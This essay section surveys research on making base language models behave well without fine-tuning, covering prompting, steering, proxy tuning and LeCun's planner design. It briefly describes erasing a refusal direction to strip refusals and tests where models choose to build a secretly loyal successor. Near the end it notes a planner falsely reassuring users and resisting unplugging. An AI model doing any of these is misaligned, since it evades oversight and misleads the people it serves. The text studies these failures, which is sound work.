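Many of the test prompts also ask for something harmful. A short refusal is an acceptable reply to those, and instruction-tuned models produce refusals fairly often. The frightened user's question is harder in this respect because a refusal is not a good answer.

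## How rare is good behavior in an untuned model, and can it be made common without training?

Premise 2 is that the base policy rarely gives good answers to some important prompts. Testing this properly requires pretrained models that have learned only to predict text. If the premise holds, the model's proposals have to change, but that doesn't necessarily require retraining, because a longer prompt can change them without changing the weights.

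### How often pretrained models refuse

Most measurements concern refusals, which are easy to count. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three pretrained models and to a chat-tuned version of each. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the pretrained models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

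Two of the pretrained models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so they may have picked up refusals from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text collected before then, but it still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat-tuned version wrote long, moralizing ones. The pretrained LLaMA also sometimes just repeated the request.

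These figures are shares of requests, not values of p. Kissane and colleagues always took the most likely next token, so a request that the model would refuse in 40% of samples could count as one it never refuses. The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. A comment under the post reports that Pythia 12B, an older pretrained model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare question-and-answer format. When the prompt began with a short description of a polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were only claims not to understand.

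Newer pretrained models vary just as widely. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, before any instruction training, a Qwen model refused 97.5% of 200 harmful requests, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. A likely reason is that developers now filter pretraining text for safety or add examples of safe behavior to it, so a "pretrained" model may already have had some safety training.

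Several groups have deliberately pretrained models to behave more safely. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a standard pretrained model completed unsafe prompts 44% of the time, compared with 11% for one pretrained for safety. On a different test, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cut the rate from 9.9% to between 1% and 3% by adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied choices other than refusal by giving pretrained models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as building a successor that is secretly loyal to the model's own goals. An ordinary pretrained model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered this to 9%. After both models received the same fine-tuning and a prompt asking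 for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the ordinary model still picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on the added documents did so 9% of the time. The fine-tuning data mostly covered misuse, so this result does not fairly compare the two kinds of training, but it does show that pretraining, like fine-tuning, can make good behavior common.

So premise 2 is often false for openly harmful requests. If a model refuses 30% or more of them by default, a filter can easily find a refusal among its samples. But the frightened user's question is not a harmful request.

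### When only the opening words are rare

Some behavior is rare only because its first few words are rare. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave pretrained models 330 harmful requests and wrote the opening words of the reply for them. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Gemma-7B, pretrained |
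|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opening, the chat-tuned versions gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. A five-word opening therefore brought the pretrained models close to the tuned ones. Qi and colleagues point out that this is natural, since text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to grant the request.

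The probability of a good answer that starts with a particular opening is

P(opening) × P(good answer | opening)

Suppose a pretrained model starts with "I apologize, but I cannot" one time in a thousand, and 98% of the replies that start this way are acceptable. If no other opening leads to an acceptable reply, the probability p of an acceptable reply is about 0.001, and rejection sampling needs about 1,000 draws. If the opening is written into the reply in advance, a single draw succeeds 98% of the time, so the low p does not mean the behavior is hard to get.

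Supplying the opening works only if something reads each prompt and chooses the right opening for it. If a hospital started every reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", it would turn away the people asking about visiting hours. "Which medicine is it?" would suit the frightened user and hardly anyone else.

### Does the same hold for careful help?

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in ordinary helpful answers. On general requests, the pretrained Llama-2-7B beat its instruction-tuned version in only 2.4% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality. Yet the pretrained model gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than a good answer to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned model. The pretrained model could match answers to requests about as well as the tuned one,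 but it gave even the right answers too little probability to generate them.

They then changed the frozen model's token probabilities with three handwritten rules. One slowly raised the probability of ending the answer, another penalized repetition, and the third raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. The rules were the same for every prompt and used no judge or tuned model. The win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, a large gain for such crude rules, though the model still lost about three comparisons in four.

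Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how far tuning changes individual tokens. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests and checked, at each position, how the pretrained Llama-2-7B ranked the token the chat model chose. The pretrained model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the differences were largest near the start of the answer.

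Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. But changing a few tokens can greatly change the probability of a whole answer. In a 200-token answer, 5% of the tokens is ten. If the pretrained model gives each of those ten a probability of 10%, they alone make the wording ten billion times less likely than if the model were certain of them. Other good wordings exist, so p is not that small, but "superficial" differences are enough to make a good answer too rare for best-of-N to find. A prompt might also fix such differences.

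### Honesty about uncertainty

A good answer is also honest about uncertainty, and pretrained models do surprisingly well at one part of this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) sampled many answers to each factual question and grouped them by meaning. If 70% of the samples mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence. Pretrained models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions disrupted this calibration, as did having the model reason before answering.

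However, the user never sees this confidence. The model may answer "Paris" in seven samples out of ten and something else in the other three, without expressing doubt in any of them. An operator could sample 20 answers and report how far they agree. This takes no training, but it requires generating 20 answers instead of one, and it works best for short factual answers, which are easy to group.

Saying "I don't know" in a single answer is a different behavior, and it does seem to be rare without training. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model "rarely abstains" at the start of this stage of training, even after some instruction training. The developers therefore fine-tuned it on examples, two-thirds of which were abstentions, before using reinforcement learning to teach it when to abstain.

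Fine-tuning does not reliably fix the problem either. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with versions at later stages of training. Training made the model better at declining questions it could not answer, except when the question left out necessary information, as the frightened user's does by not naming the medicine. The final reinforcement learning stage made the model worse overall at declining unanswerable questions.

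### Worked examples in the prompt

The easiest way to change the proposals is to put more text before the user's question. The weights stay frozen, but the probability of each answer now depends on the longer prompt. Lin and colleagues built a prompt called URIAL from a general description of a good assistant and three worked examples. In one example, the user asked for ways to torture a friend who had stolen money. The reply they wrote comforted the user, explained the ethical problem and suggested something better to do.

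They tested URIAL on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful or adversarial ones. GPT-4 scored helpfulness and ChatGPT scored safety, both from 1 to 5:

| Model | Method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Pretrained, simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | Pretrained, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B | Pretrained, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | Chat-tuned | 4.10 | 5.00 |
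| Llama-2-70B | Pretrained, simple template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B | Pretrained, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B | Chat-tuned | 4.50 | 5.00 |

A prompt of a thousand tokens took a pretrained model from dangerous to roughly as good as its tuned version, at least on these tests. This is strong evidence against concluding that the weights must change because the proposals must. The prompt is the same for every user, so a system can process it once and reuse the stored result. Fetching the most similar examples from a collection of 800,000 for each request worked less well than using three carefully written ones, and reached a safety score of only 2.17 with Llama-2-7B.

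Later tests were less kind to the method. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10:

| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
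| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also used, did slightly better on the first turn with URIAL than with tuning. With URIAL, the two more capable models did much worse than their tuned versions, especially on the second turn. The second turn matters for the frightened user because a good first reply may only ask which medicine it is, leaving most of the help for the next reply. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. Adding more one-turn examples stopped helping after about 10 to 30.

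Zhao and colleagues also found that part of URIAL's success came from the sampling settings. When it always took the most likely token, with a penalty on repetition, the pretrained Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Ordinary random sampling made the pretrained model much worse, while the tuned model did well under every setting. This is a problem for using best-of-N with a pretrained model. Always taking the most likely token gives the same answer every time, so there is nothing to select from, and the randomness that makes the candidates differ also makes them worse.

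A prompt can still be useful without matching tuning. Suppose the hospital writes three example replies to worried patients, and these raise p for the frightened user from 0.001 to 0.3. Seven answers in ten would still be bad, but eight draws would now include a good one 94% of the time, up from 0.8%. A modest change to the proposals can therefore greatly reduce the number of draws that selection needs. It remains unclear how much p rises on the hard prompts, since an average score over 800 ordinary requests doesn't measure that.

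### Having the model revise its own draft

A system can also build the extra text as it runs by having the model write a draft, then a criticism of the draft, then a new version with both in the prompt. If the draft begins "Yes, stop" and the criticism is that some medicines are dangerous to stop suddenly, a careful second version becomes much more likely. The new proposals come from the same frozen weights, so this is a form of prompting in which the model writes part of the prompt.

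If the draft, criticism and revision are 500 tokens each, a revised answer takes 1,500 tokens, far fewer than 1,000 draws would take. The criticism is the weak step, because a model that seldom writes a good answer may also seldom notice what is missing from a bad one, and a wrong criticism can spoil a good draft. But recognizing a fault is often easier than avoiding it, so the method can succeed where a single draft fails. The model must also criticize and revise on request, and a pretrained model may just continue the conversation or repeat the question.

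### Steering internal activations

Another approach changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its layers. Kissane and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 32 harmful requests and over 32 harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the activations of pretrained models as they wrote raised their refusals of harmful requests from 48% to over 88%. The direction could come from the pretrained model itself, so no tuned model was needed. The method adds almost no computation per answer, since the system only adds a fixed list of numbers at one layer.

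Removing the same direction almost eliminated refusals in the pretrained Qwen and Gemma models, so chat tuning had apparently strengthened a mechanism they already had. Removing it did not work in LLaMA 1, which suggests that tuning changed more in that model, although the model's general weakness could also explain the difference.

But the direction makes refusals more likely whether or not they are appropriate. Kissane and colleagues also used it to make the pretrained models refuse harmless requests. As with a fixed opening, something else has to decide when to apply it.

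Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, took that decision from a tuned model. They wanted frozen models to solve mathematics problems by the kind of long reasoning that other models learn in training. Their system works as follows:

1. The pretrained model and the tuned one each predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the system writes that token.
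3. If they disagree, a classifier reads the tuned model's activations and picks one of 5 to 15 types of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
4. The system adds the matching direction to the pretrained model's activations, and that model writes the token.

Steering closed about 76% of the gap between the pretrained and tuned models when the tuned model had learned by reinforcement learning, while acting on only 5% to 12% of the tokens. When the tuned model had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning, steering closed only 11%. The 76% result suggests that long reasoning can be rare for much the same reason as refusal, because the pretrained model seldom starts the right kind of step. But this method does not remove the need for tuning, because it requires a tuned model of the same size. It runs two models for every token, and the researchers trained the steering directions to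 reproduce the tuned model's choices.

### Borrowing probabilities from a small tuned model

A smaller tuned model may be enough. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took two versions of a small model, one tuned and one not, and used the difference between them to steer a large pretrained model. For each possible next token,

new probability ∝ large model's probability × (small tuned model's probability / small untuned model's probability)

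Suppose the large model starts its reply to the frightened user with "Which" one time in a thousand. If the small untuned model does the same but the small tuned model does so 30% of the time, "Which" gets a weight of 300. If the other tokens keep the same odds relative to one another, the steered model starts with "Which" 30% of the time.

This has the same form as reweighting by a judge, but the small models supply a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The system can therefore draw from the new distribution directly, without having to find the rare token in a batch of samples. Liu and colleagues used a small model tuned on mathematics problems with an unusual answer format to reweight a large model's tokens. Over 99.7% of the large model's answers used the format, although it had not learned the format itself.

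Their main experiment steered the pretrained Llama-2-70B with the 7B models from the same family:

| Test | 7B, tuned | 70B, pretrained | 70B, steered | 70B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on open-ended requests | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Toxic continuations | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| Correct mathematics answers | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |

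Across all the tests, steering closed 88% of the gap between the pretrained and tuned versions of the 70B model. It did better than direct tuning on truthfulness, perhaps because direct tuning disturbs some of what the large model learned in pretraining. The system runs three models for every token, with 84 billion parameters in total instead of 70 billion. That takes about a fifth more computation, far less than 1,000 draws would take.

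Much of the improvement came from the small tuned model, which by itself was nearly as good as the steered large model on everything but mathematics (first column). In mathematics, steering recovered only about half of the gain from tuning. In programming, a steered large model was usually no better than the small tuned model alone. The method seems to transfer manner and caution much better than skill at long tasks. It also requires access to token probabilities, which rules out some rented models, and the models must normally share a vocabulary.

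*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a small model to make large ones both safer and faster. The small model is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned to return to a refusal even after a reply has started harmfully. It drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which takes less time than writing them one by one. While the two models mostly agree, the system normally chooses among tokens that both rank highly. If they often disagree, which tends to happen on harmful requests, it also allows tokens that only the small model ranks highly. Premise 1 then fails outright, because the candidates no longer come from the large model alone.

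Wang and colleagues tested this by supplying the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-chat went on to give a harmful answer 33% of the time without the borrowed proposals and 3.6% with them, compared with 1.2% after direct fine-tuning. For Vicuna-7B, a model with weaker safety training, the borrowed proposals reduced the rate from 68% to 10.9%, while direct fine-tuning reduced it only to 20.6%. Direct fine-tuning also raised the share of harmless but sensitive questions that Llama-2-7B-chat refused from 20% to 29.6%, while the borrowed proposals raised it only to 20.8%.

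With Llama-2-13B-chat, the system took 29% less time per token than the large model alone, but its mathematics score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%. The small model was very weak at mathematics and sometimes caused the system to choose a worse token than the large model would have chosen alone. All the large models in this experiment had already received chat training, so the results show how to strengthen safe behavior but not how to create it in a pretrained model.

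A system can also use a harmful model as an example of what to avoid. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *SafeInfer*, fine-tuned a model to answer harmful questions and then steered Llama-2-7B-chat away from the outputs that model favored. Averaged over six sets of harmful questions, this cut harmful answers from 30% to 4%. Steering the activations with safe examples cut them only to 20%, and combining the two methods cut them to 3%. In this comparison, using a second model's probabilities worked better than using a single activation direction, but it requires running a second model of similar size.

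### The fine-tuning behind the alternatives

All of these borrowing methods take their new probabilities from a model that somebody fine-tuned. Liu and colleagues did not change the 70B model's weights, but its good behavior came from a 7B model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. An operator can avoid the expense of tuning the large model and can use one small model to steer several large ones. These methods show that the weights of the model in use don't have to change, but not that a system can do without fine-tuning altogether.

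Worked examples in the prompt come closest to showing that good behavior can be made common without training, because people can write them. Even so, Lin and colleagues based the style of their examples partly on answers from ChatGPT, which had learned that style in fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues removed the URIAL prompt's written rules, which told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and kept its examples. The pretrained Mistral-7B v0.2 scored about the same, so the prompt's effect came from the examples, and the rules made no clear difference.

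Operators mostly rely on written instructions, since nobody can supply an example for every case. Models learn to follow them reliably largely through tuning. Reflection AI trained its model, which could already follow instructions, on tasks where an instruction applies only under some condition or must hold through a whole conversation. The model's score on a separate test of instruction following rose by 24.7% during this stage. A hospital that writes "if the patient has not named the medicine, ask which one it is" depends on that kind of training.

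## Can a planner find good actions that no trained policy proposes?

Every method so far gets its candidates from a trained model, whether that is the base policy, a prompted version of it or a small tuned model whose probabilities are used to adjust the base policy's. A planner doesn't need a trained model to propose candidates, because it can test actions in a simulation, including ones no model has suggested, and carry out those with the best predicted results. For such a planner, Premise 1, that the constraint only selects among the base policy's proposals, is false.

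A planner can find good actions without a trained policy when there are few possibilities to try, or when a plan's score rises steadily as the plan improves. Writing a helpful reply meets neither condition well. Strong planners have usually used a trained policy to suggest where to search.

### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system built around a world model. In a lecture that Brown University reported, he defined this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. The design works as follows:

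1. A perception module estimates the current state, s₀.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action, sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).
4. A cost module scores each predicted state, and the planner adds up the scores: F = C(s₁) + … + C(s_T).
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower F, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the cost is low.
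6. The system carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

Engineers call this model-predictive control, and the basic method dates from the 1950s. LeCun's version differs in that the system learns the world model and part of the cost function from data.

LeCun's 2024 slides divide the cost function into two parts. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives, which the system cannot change, add a penalty for anything unsafe along the way. Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medicine to a ward. The task objective measures its distance from the ward at the end of the plan. A guardrail could add a large penalty for any predicted state in which the robot is within half a meter of a person, so a plan that reaches the ward by brushing past a patient would score badly. Because the world is not fully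 predictable, LeCun also suggests simulating several possible futures and planning for the average or the worst of them.

For long tasks, the planner works at several levels. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport and catch a flight. "Reach the airport" then becomes the goal for a lower level, which plans to go down to the street and find a taxi.

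LeCun argues that specifying an objective is simpler and more robust than specifying behavior, because the system can adapt when conditions change. If someone blocks the usual corridor, a robot can find a route it never took in training. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun thinks future robots should be able to perform actions they were not trained for.

### What "safe by construction" covers

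LeCun contrasts this design with language models, whose objective comes only from the prompt. He calls the prompt a weak specification because its effect depends on how developers trained the model. In Digital Watch's interview *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said an objective-driven system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

But the planner applies the guardrails to predicted states. If the world model wrongly predicts that a patient will stand still, a plan can satisfy every guardrail and still end in a collision. LeCun conceded in the same interview that designing or training the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". He expects engineers to solve it gradually, just as they gradually made jet engines reliable.

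His case against language models also uses the earlier formula for a chain of steps that must all succeed. If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, only 37% of 100-token answers are correct, assuming again that the model never recovers from a mistake. A planner's errors can accumulate too, because it bases each prediction on the state it predicted before. Planning again after every action limits this accumulation, but it is a way of recovering from mistakes, which the calculation assumes the language model never does.

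LeCun's recent remarks on fine-tuning are mixed. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast interview, he dismissed the idea that more human instruction and new variants of reinforcement learning would turn language models into superintelligence. French Tech Journal describes a May 2026 interview in which he explained why he considers language models intrinsically unsafe. Yet in Seoul that October, while arguing against fears of uncontrollable AI, he said developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. He may mean that fine-tuning reduces the danger without guaranteeing safety, which is a weaker objection than his slides suggest.

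LeCun's alternative is at an early stage. His startup, AMI Labs, plans to apply world models to industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). "It's not going to happen next year", he said of the company's ambitions.

### How many plans there are to search

If an agent has b possible actions at each step, there are b^H possible plans of H steps. With 20 actions and ten steps, there are about 10 trillion plans, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four months. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token replies.

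A planner that tries plans at random is doing rejection sampling with a very poor base policy. If one of the 20 actions is good at each of ten steps, a random plan succeeds about one time in 10 trillion. The language-model agent considered earlier has a 0.2 chance of proposing a good action at each step, so it succeeds about one time in 10 million. That is about a million times as often as random planning, though still too rare for ordinary sampling. A planner that doesn't use the agent's proposals needs some other way to narrow the search.

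Dynamic programming can find good actions without a policy to propose them. It starts from the last step and works backward, recording the best action in every state. With 1,000 states, 20 actions and ten steps, this takes 200,000 predictions, compared with about 10 trillion for trying every sequence of actions. But the planner must list all the states, and in a conversation almost every sequence of words leads to a new state.

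If the actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles, the planner can use gradients. It calculates how a small change to each action would change the total cost F, then adjusts all the actions at once:

a ← a − η · ∂F/∂a

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient with respect to every action, so the computation per adjustment grows in proportion to H. LeCun recommends other methods when the cost jumps as the actions change. Gradients also fail where the cost is flat. If a wide pillar is directly in front of the robot, a slight turn in either direction still ends in a collision, so the gradient does not favor turning.

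The cross-entropy method doesn't need slopes. It draws a batch of plans from a simple distribution, keeps the best ones, fits a new distribution to them and draws again. Suppose the agent with 20 actions draws 800 plans per round, scores each by its number of good actions and keeps the best 80. In the first round, the average plan has half a good action, but the best 80 average about two, so the chance of a good action at each step rises from 5% to about 20%. After two more rounds it is about 72%, and a few percent of the plans in the fourth batch are good at every step. The planner has then used 3,200 simulations to find a plan that the first distribution would produce about once in 10 trillion draws.

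Partial credit makes this possible. If every plan except a complete success got the same score, the 800 plans would almost certainly all tie, and the choice of the "best" 80 would be arbitrary. The value functions for partial answers were nearly flat for the same reason.

### Planning with a real robot arm

V-JEPA 2-AC, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, plans this way with real robots. Meta trained the world model on a large collection of videos and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The system took about 16 seconds to choose each movement, simulating 800 candidates in each of ten rounds. In laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

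This is good evidence that a planner can find actions a trained policy rarely proposes. But the system planned only one movement ahead, and people gave it pictures of the intermediate goals, such as the gripper holding the cup. The pictures divided a long task into short ones and supplied the partial credit the search needs. The system also took sixteen seconds per movement, which is acceptable for moving cups but too slow for driving a car.

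### Searching over text

COLD, a method from 2022, applies gradients to whole sentences. It represents a sentence as a table with one number for every possible token at every position. An energy function measures how badly the sentence violates the user's constraints. COLD repeatedly adjusts the whole table to lower the energy, adding some random noise, and finally converts the numbers into words.

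In principle, this method can reach sentences that the language model would almost never write. But nearly all sequences of tokens are nonsense, and for almost any constraint, some nonsense satisfies it. To keep the text readable, COLD therefore includes the language model's probabilities in the energy, and when it converts the table into words, it chooses among the tokens that the language model ranks highest. It thus still relies on the frozen model's proposals.

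Planning a reply to the frightened user would be even harder than planning for the robot arm, which only requires predicting how a cup will look after a small movement. The planner would have to predict what the user would understand, whether they would take the next dose and what the drug would then do. No one has a world model that can do this reliably.

### Why strong planners learn what to propose

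Chess offers much better conditions for planning than conversation. The rules are a perfect world model, and the result of the game is a perfect judge. Even so, a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are almost 3 quadrillion sequences of ten. DeepMind's AlphaZero handles this with a trained network that gives each legal move a probability before the search examines it. The search then tries the move with the highest value of

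Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c sets how much the search explores. Among untried moves, one with P = 0.3 gets 300 times the exploration bonus of one with P = 0.001. The search can still try the unlikely move, because that move's bonus grows as the search tries other moves.

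AlphaZero started with random play. During training, the search found better moves than the network proposed, the network learned to propose those moves, and the next search started from better proposals. The finished system beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. Search also helped after training. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system for Go, had a rating of 3,055 using only its network and 5,185 when it also searched, a gap large enough to win nearly every game.

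So a planner can find good actions that no policy proposed, but finding them took millions of training games, and the system stored what it learned in a policy's weights.

LeCun's design contains the same step. LeCun (2022) calls planning "Mode-2" and acting directly from a policy "Mode-1". He describes planning as "onerous" because it runs the world model repeatedly and occupies it with one task at a time. He therefore proposes "Compiling Mode-2 into Mode-1", which means training a policy A(s) to imitate the planner by minimizing the difference between the policy's action and the planner's best action in each state. The policy can then act immediately or supply the first draft of a plan in step 2. This training amortizes the search, because the system does it once, during training, and each later action then takes little compute.

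So a design meant to be safe without fine-tuning also trains a policy to make good actions common. This still differs from ordinary fine-tuning because the examples come from a planner with explicit costs instead of from human demonstrators. The planner can also check the policy's suggestion against the guardrails before acting on it.

### Filters that replace a bad action

Planning can also have a smaller role, in a safety filter that overrides the base policy only when its next action would lead to harm. Unlike an output classifier, the filter supplies another action. This matters because refusing to act can be dangerous, as when a car is heading for an obstacle and the agent does not steer.

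In robotics, engineers often derive the replacement action from a model of the machine. If the system has a manageable number of states, they can compute a shield, which lists the actions that keep the system safe in each state. When the policy chooses an action that isn't on the list, the shield replaces it with one that is.

For continuous movement, they can use a control barrier function, h, which is positive when the system has room to stay safe and negative when it does not. The filter chooses the action closest to the requested one that satisfies

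h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(current state)

where α, between 0 and 1, limits how fast the margin can shrink. Suppose the hospital robot is moving at 2 meters a second, 5 meters from a bed, and can brake by 1 meter per second every second. It needs 2 meters to stop, so h is 3 meters. With α = 0.2, the next state must leave a margin of at least 2.4 meters. If the policy asks for more speed than that allows, the filter reduces the request just enough.

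The replacement is easy to find here because physics determines what braking does. In conversation, the closest equivalent to braking is falling back to a refusal, which may not help the frightened user.

### A guardrail that learns to recover

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, extend safety filters to language-model agents. They define a margin ℓ(s), which is negative when the system has failed, and a safety value:

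V(s) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ(sₜ)]

V is the smallest margin the agent will have from now on if it acts optimally. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

In one test, a shopping agent had a cart of seven items worth $469.89, a budget of $50 and five chances to remove an item. An unguarded Llama agent first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. With two removals left, even removing the two most expensive remaining items would leave a total of $50.99, 99 cents over budget. The third removal had therefore made failure certain, although it brought the total closer to the budget. The agent finished at $118.98. With so few items, an exact planner could have checked all 21 ways of keeping two, four of which fit the budget.

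Pandya and colleagues did not search at inference in this way. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning in simulators, so that it learned both to predict V and to choose recovery actions. Their main test was a simulated car that had to pass obstacles. The model received only a written description of the scene and could steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows results when each system chose every action:

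| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Pandya and colleagues' guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, prompted | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Newer models might do much better from a prompt alone. In the shopping test, GPT-4o already matched the trained guardrail, succeeding on seven of eight carts, while the unguarded 8B Llama agent succeeded on five.

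The researchers then used the guardrail to filter the actions of three Llama agents of different sizes. They compared it with flag-and-block, which used a classifier they had trained to detect actions that would cause an immediate crash. The guardrail had the highest success rate with all three agents. Flag-and-block had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever the classifier raised an alarm, and a moving car cannot stop instantly. Flag-and-block got no more cars to the goal than the agents did alone. Adding a recovery policy to the classifier helped little because the alarm usually came too late to avoid the obstacle.

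The trained guardrail has weaknesses too. It correctly identified 99% of the actions it could recover from but only 56% of those that would end in failure, so it often overestimated its ability to recover.

### Where the replacement comes from

With only three steering options, the guardrail can score every action and choose the best, whatever the base agent proposed, so Premise 1 fails completely. But the scores come from a fine-tuned model, so this method trains the guardrail instead of the agent. This can still be worthwhile, since one guardrail with a billion parameters protected three agents without changing their weights.

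The system relies on the base policy again when it writes text. It adds the guardrail's safety scores to a base model's token scores and samples from the result, which is another form of token-level steering. In a test with a simulated human driver, the guardrail had to give advice in words. Pandya and colleagues included the correct steering direction in its prompt, so it only had to find persuasive wording. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% with an ordinary driver and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who responded only to urgent advice. With the second driver, 57.1% of trips still failed.

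Training also requires a simulator that reliably detects whether an outcome was safe. Pandya and colleagues call building one an open challenge for many kinds of agent. A car simulator needs some geometry, but a simulator for the frightened user would need to realistically model patients' symptoms, their drugs and how they react to advice.

### The cost has to describe a good outcome

A planner with only guardrails can satisfy them without helping anyone. The hospital robot, for example, can stay away from patients by doing nothing. LeCun's task cost is meant to prevent this, but the quality of a reply to a frightened person is hard to measure, unlike distance from a ward. Someone would probably have to train a task cost for reply quality on human judgments, so it would share a reward model's weaknesses.

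Errors in the cost function are more dangerous for a planner than for best-of-N. Best-of-N limits how much more likely a bad answer can become, but a planner that searches all actions has no such limit and can choose one whose outcome the cost function wrongly scores as excellent. If the cost falls as the user sounds calmer, the lowest-cost plan may be to reassure the user falsely. The critic, the trained part of LeCun's cost module, adds another source of error because it must estimate the future cost of plans unlike any in its training data.

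The 2022 paper says little about how to avoid this. Its suggestions for the fixed part of the cost include a reward for perceiving joy in nearby people, which a planner could earn in ways nobody wants. They also include costs for low energy reserves, which would give the system a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

One could reply that the cost would use the world model's abstract description of a situation instead of raw camera images, so designers could specify something closer to well-being than to smiling faces. But LeCun wants this part of the cost to stay fixed while the world model keeps learning, so the same internal numbers might later describe something different. LeCun also expects systems as capable as a rat or a cat to come before more capable ones, which would give engineers time to find such faults.

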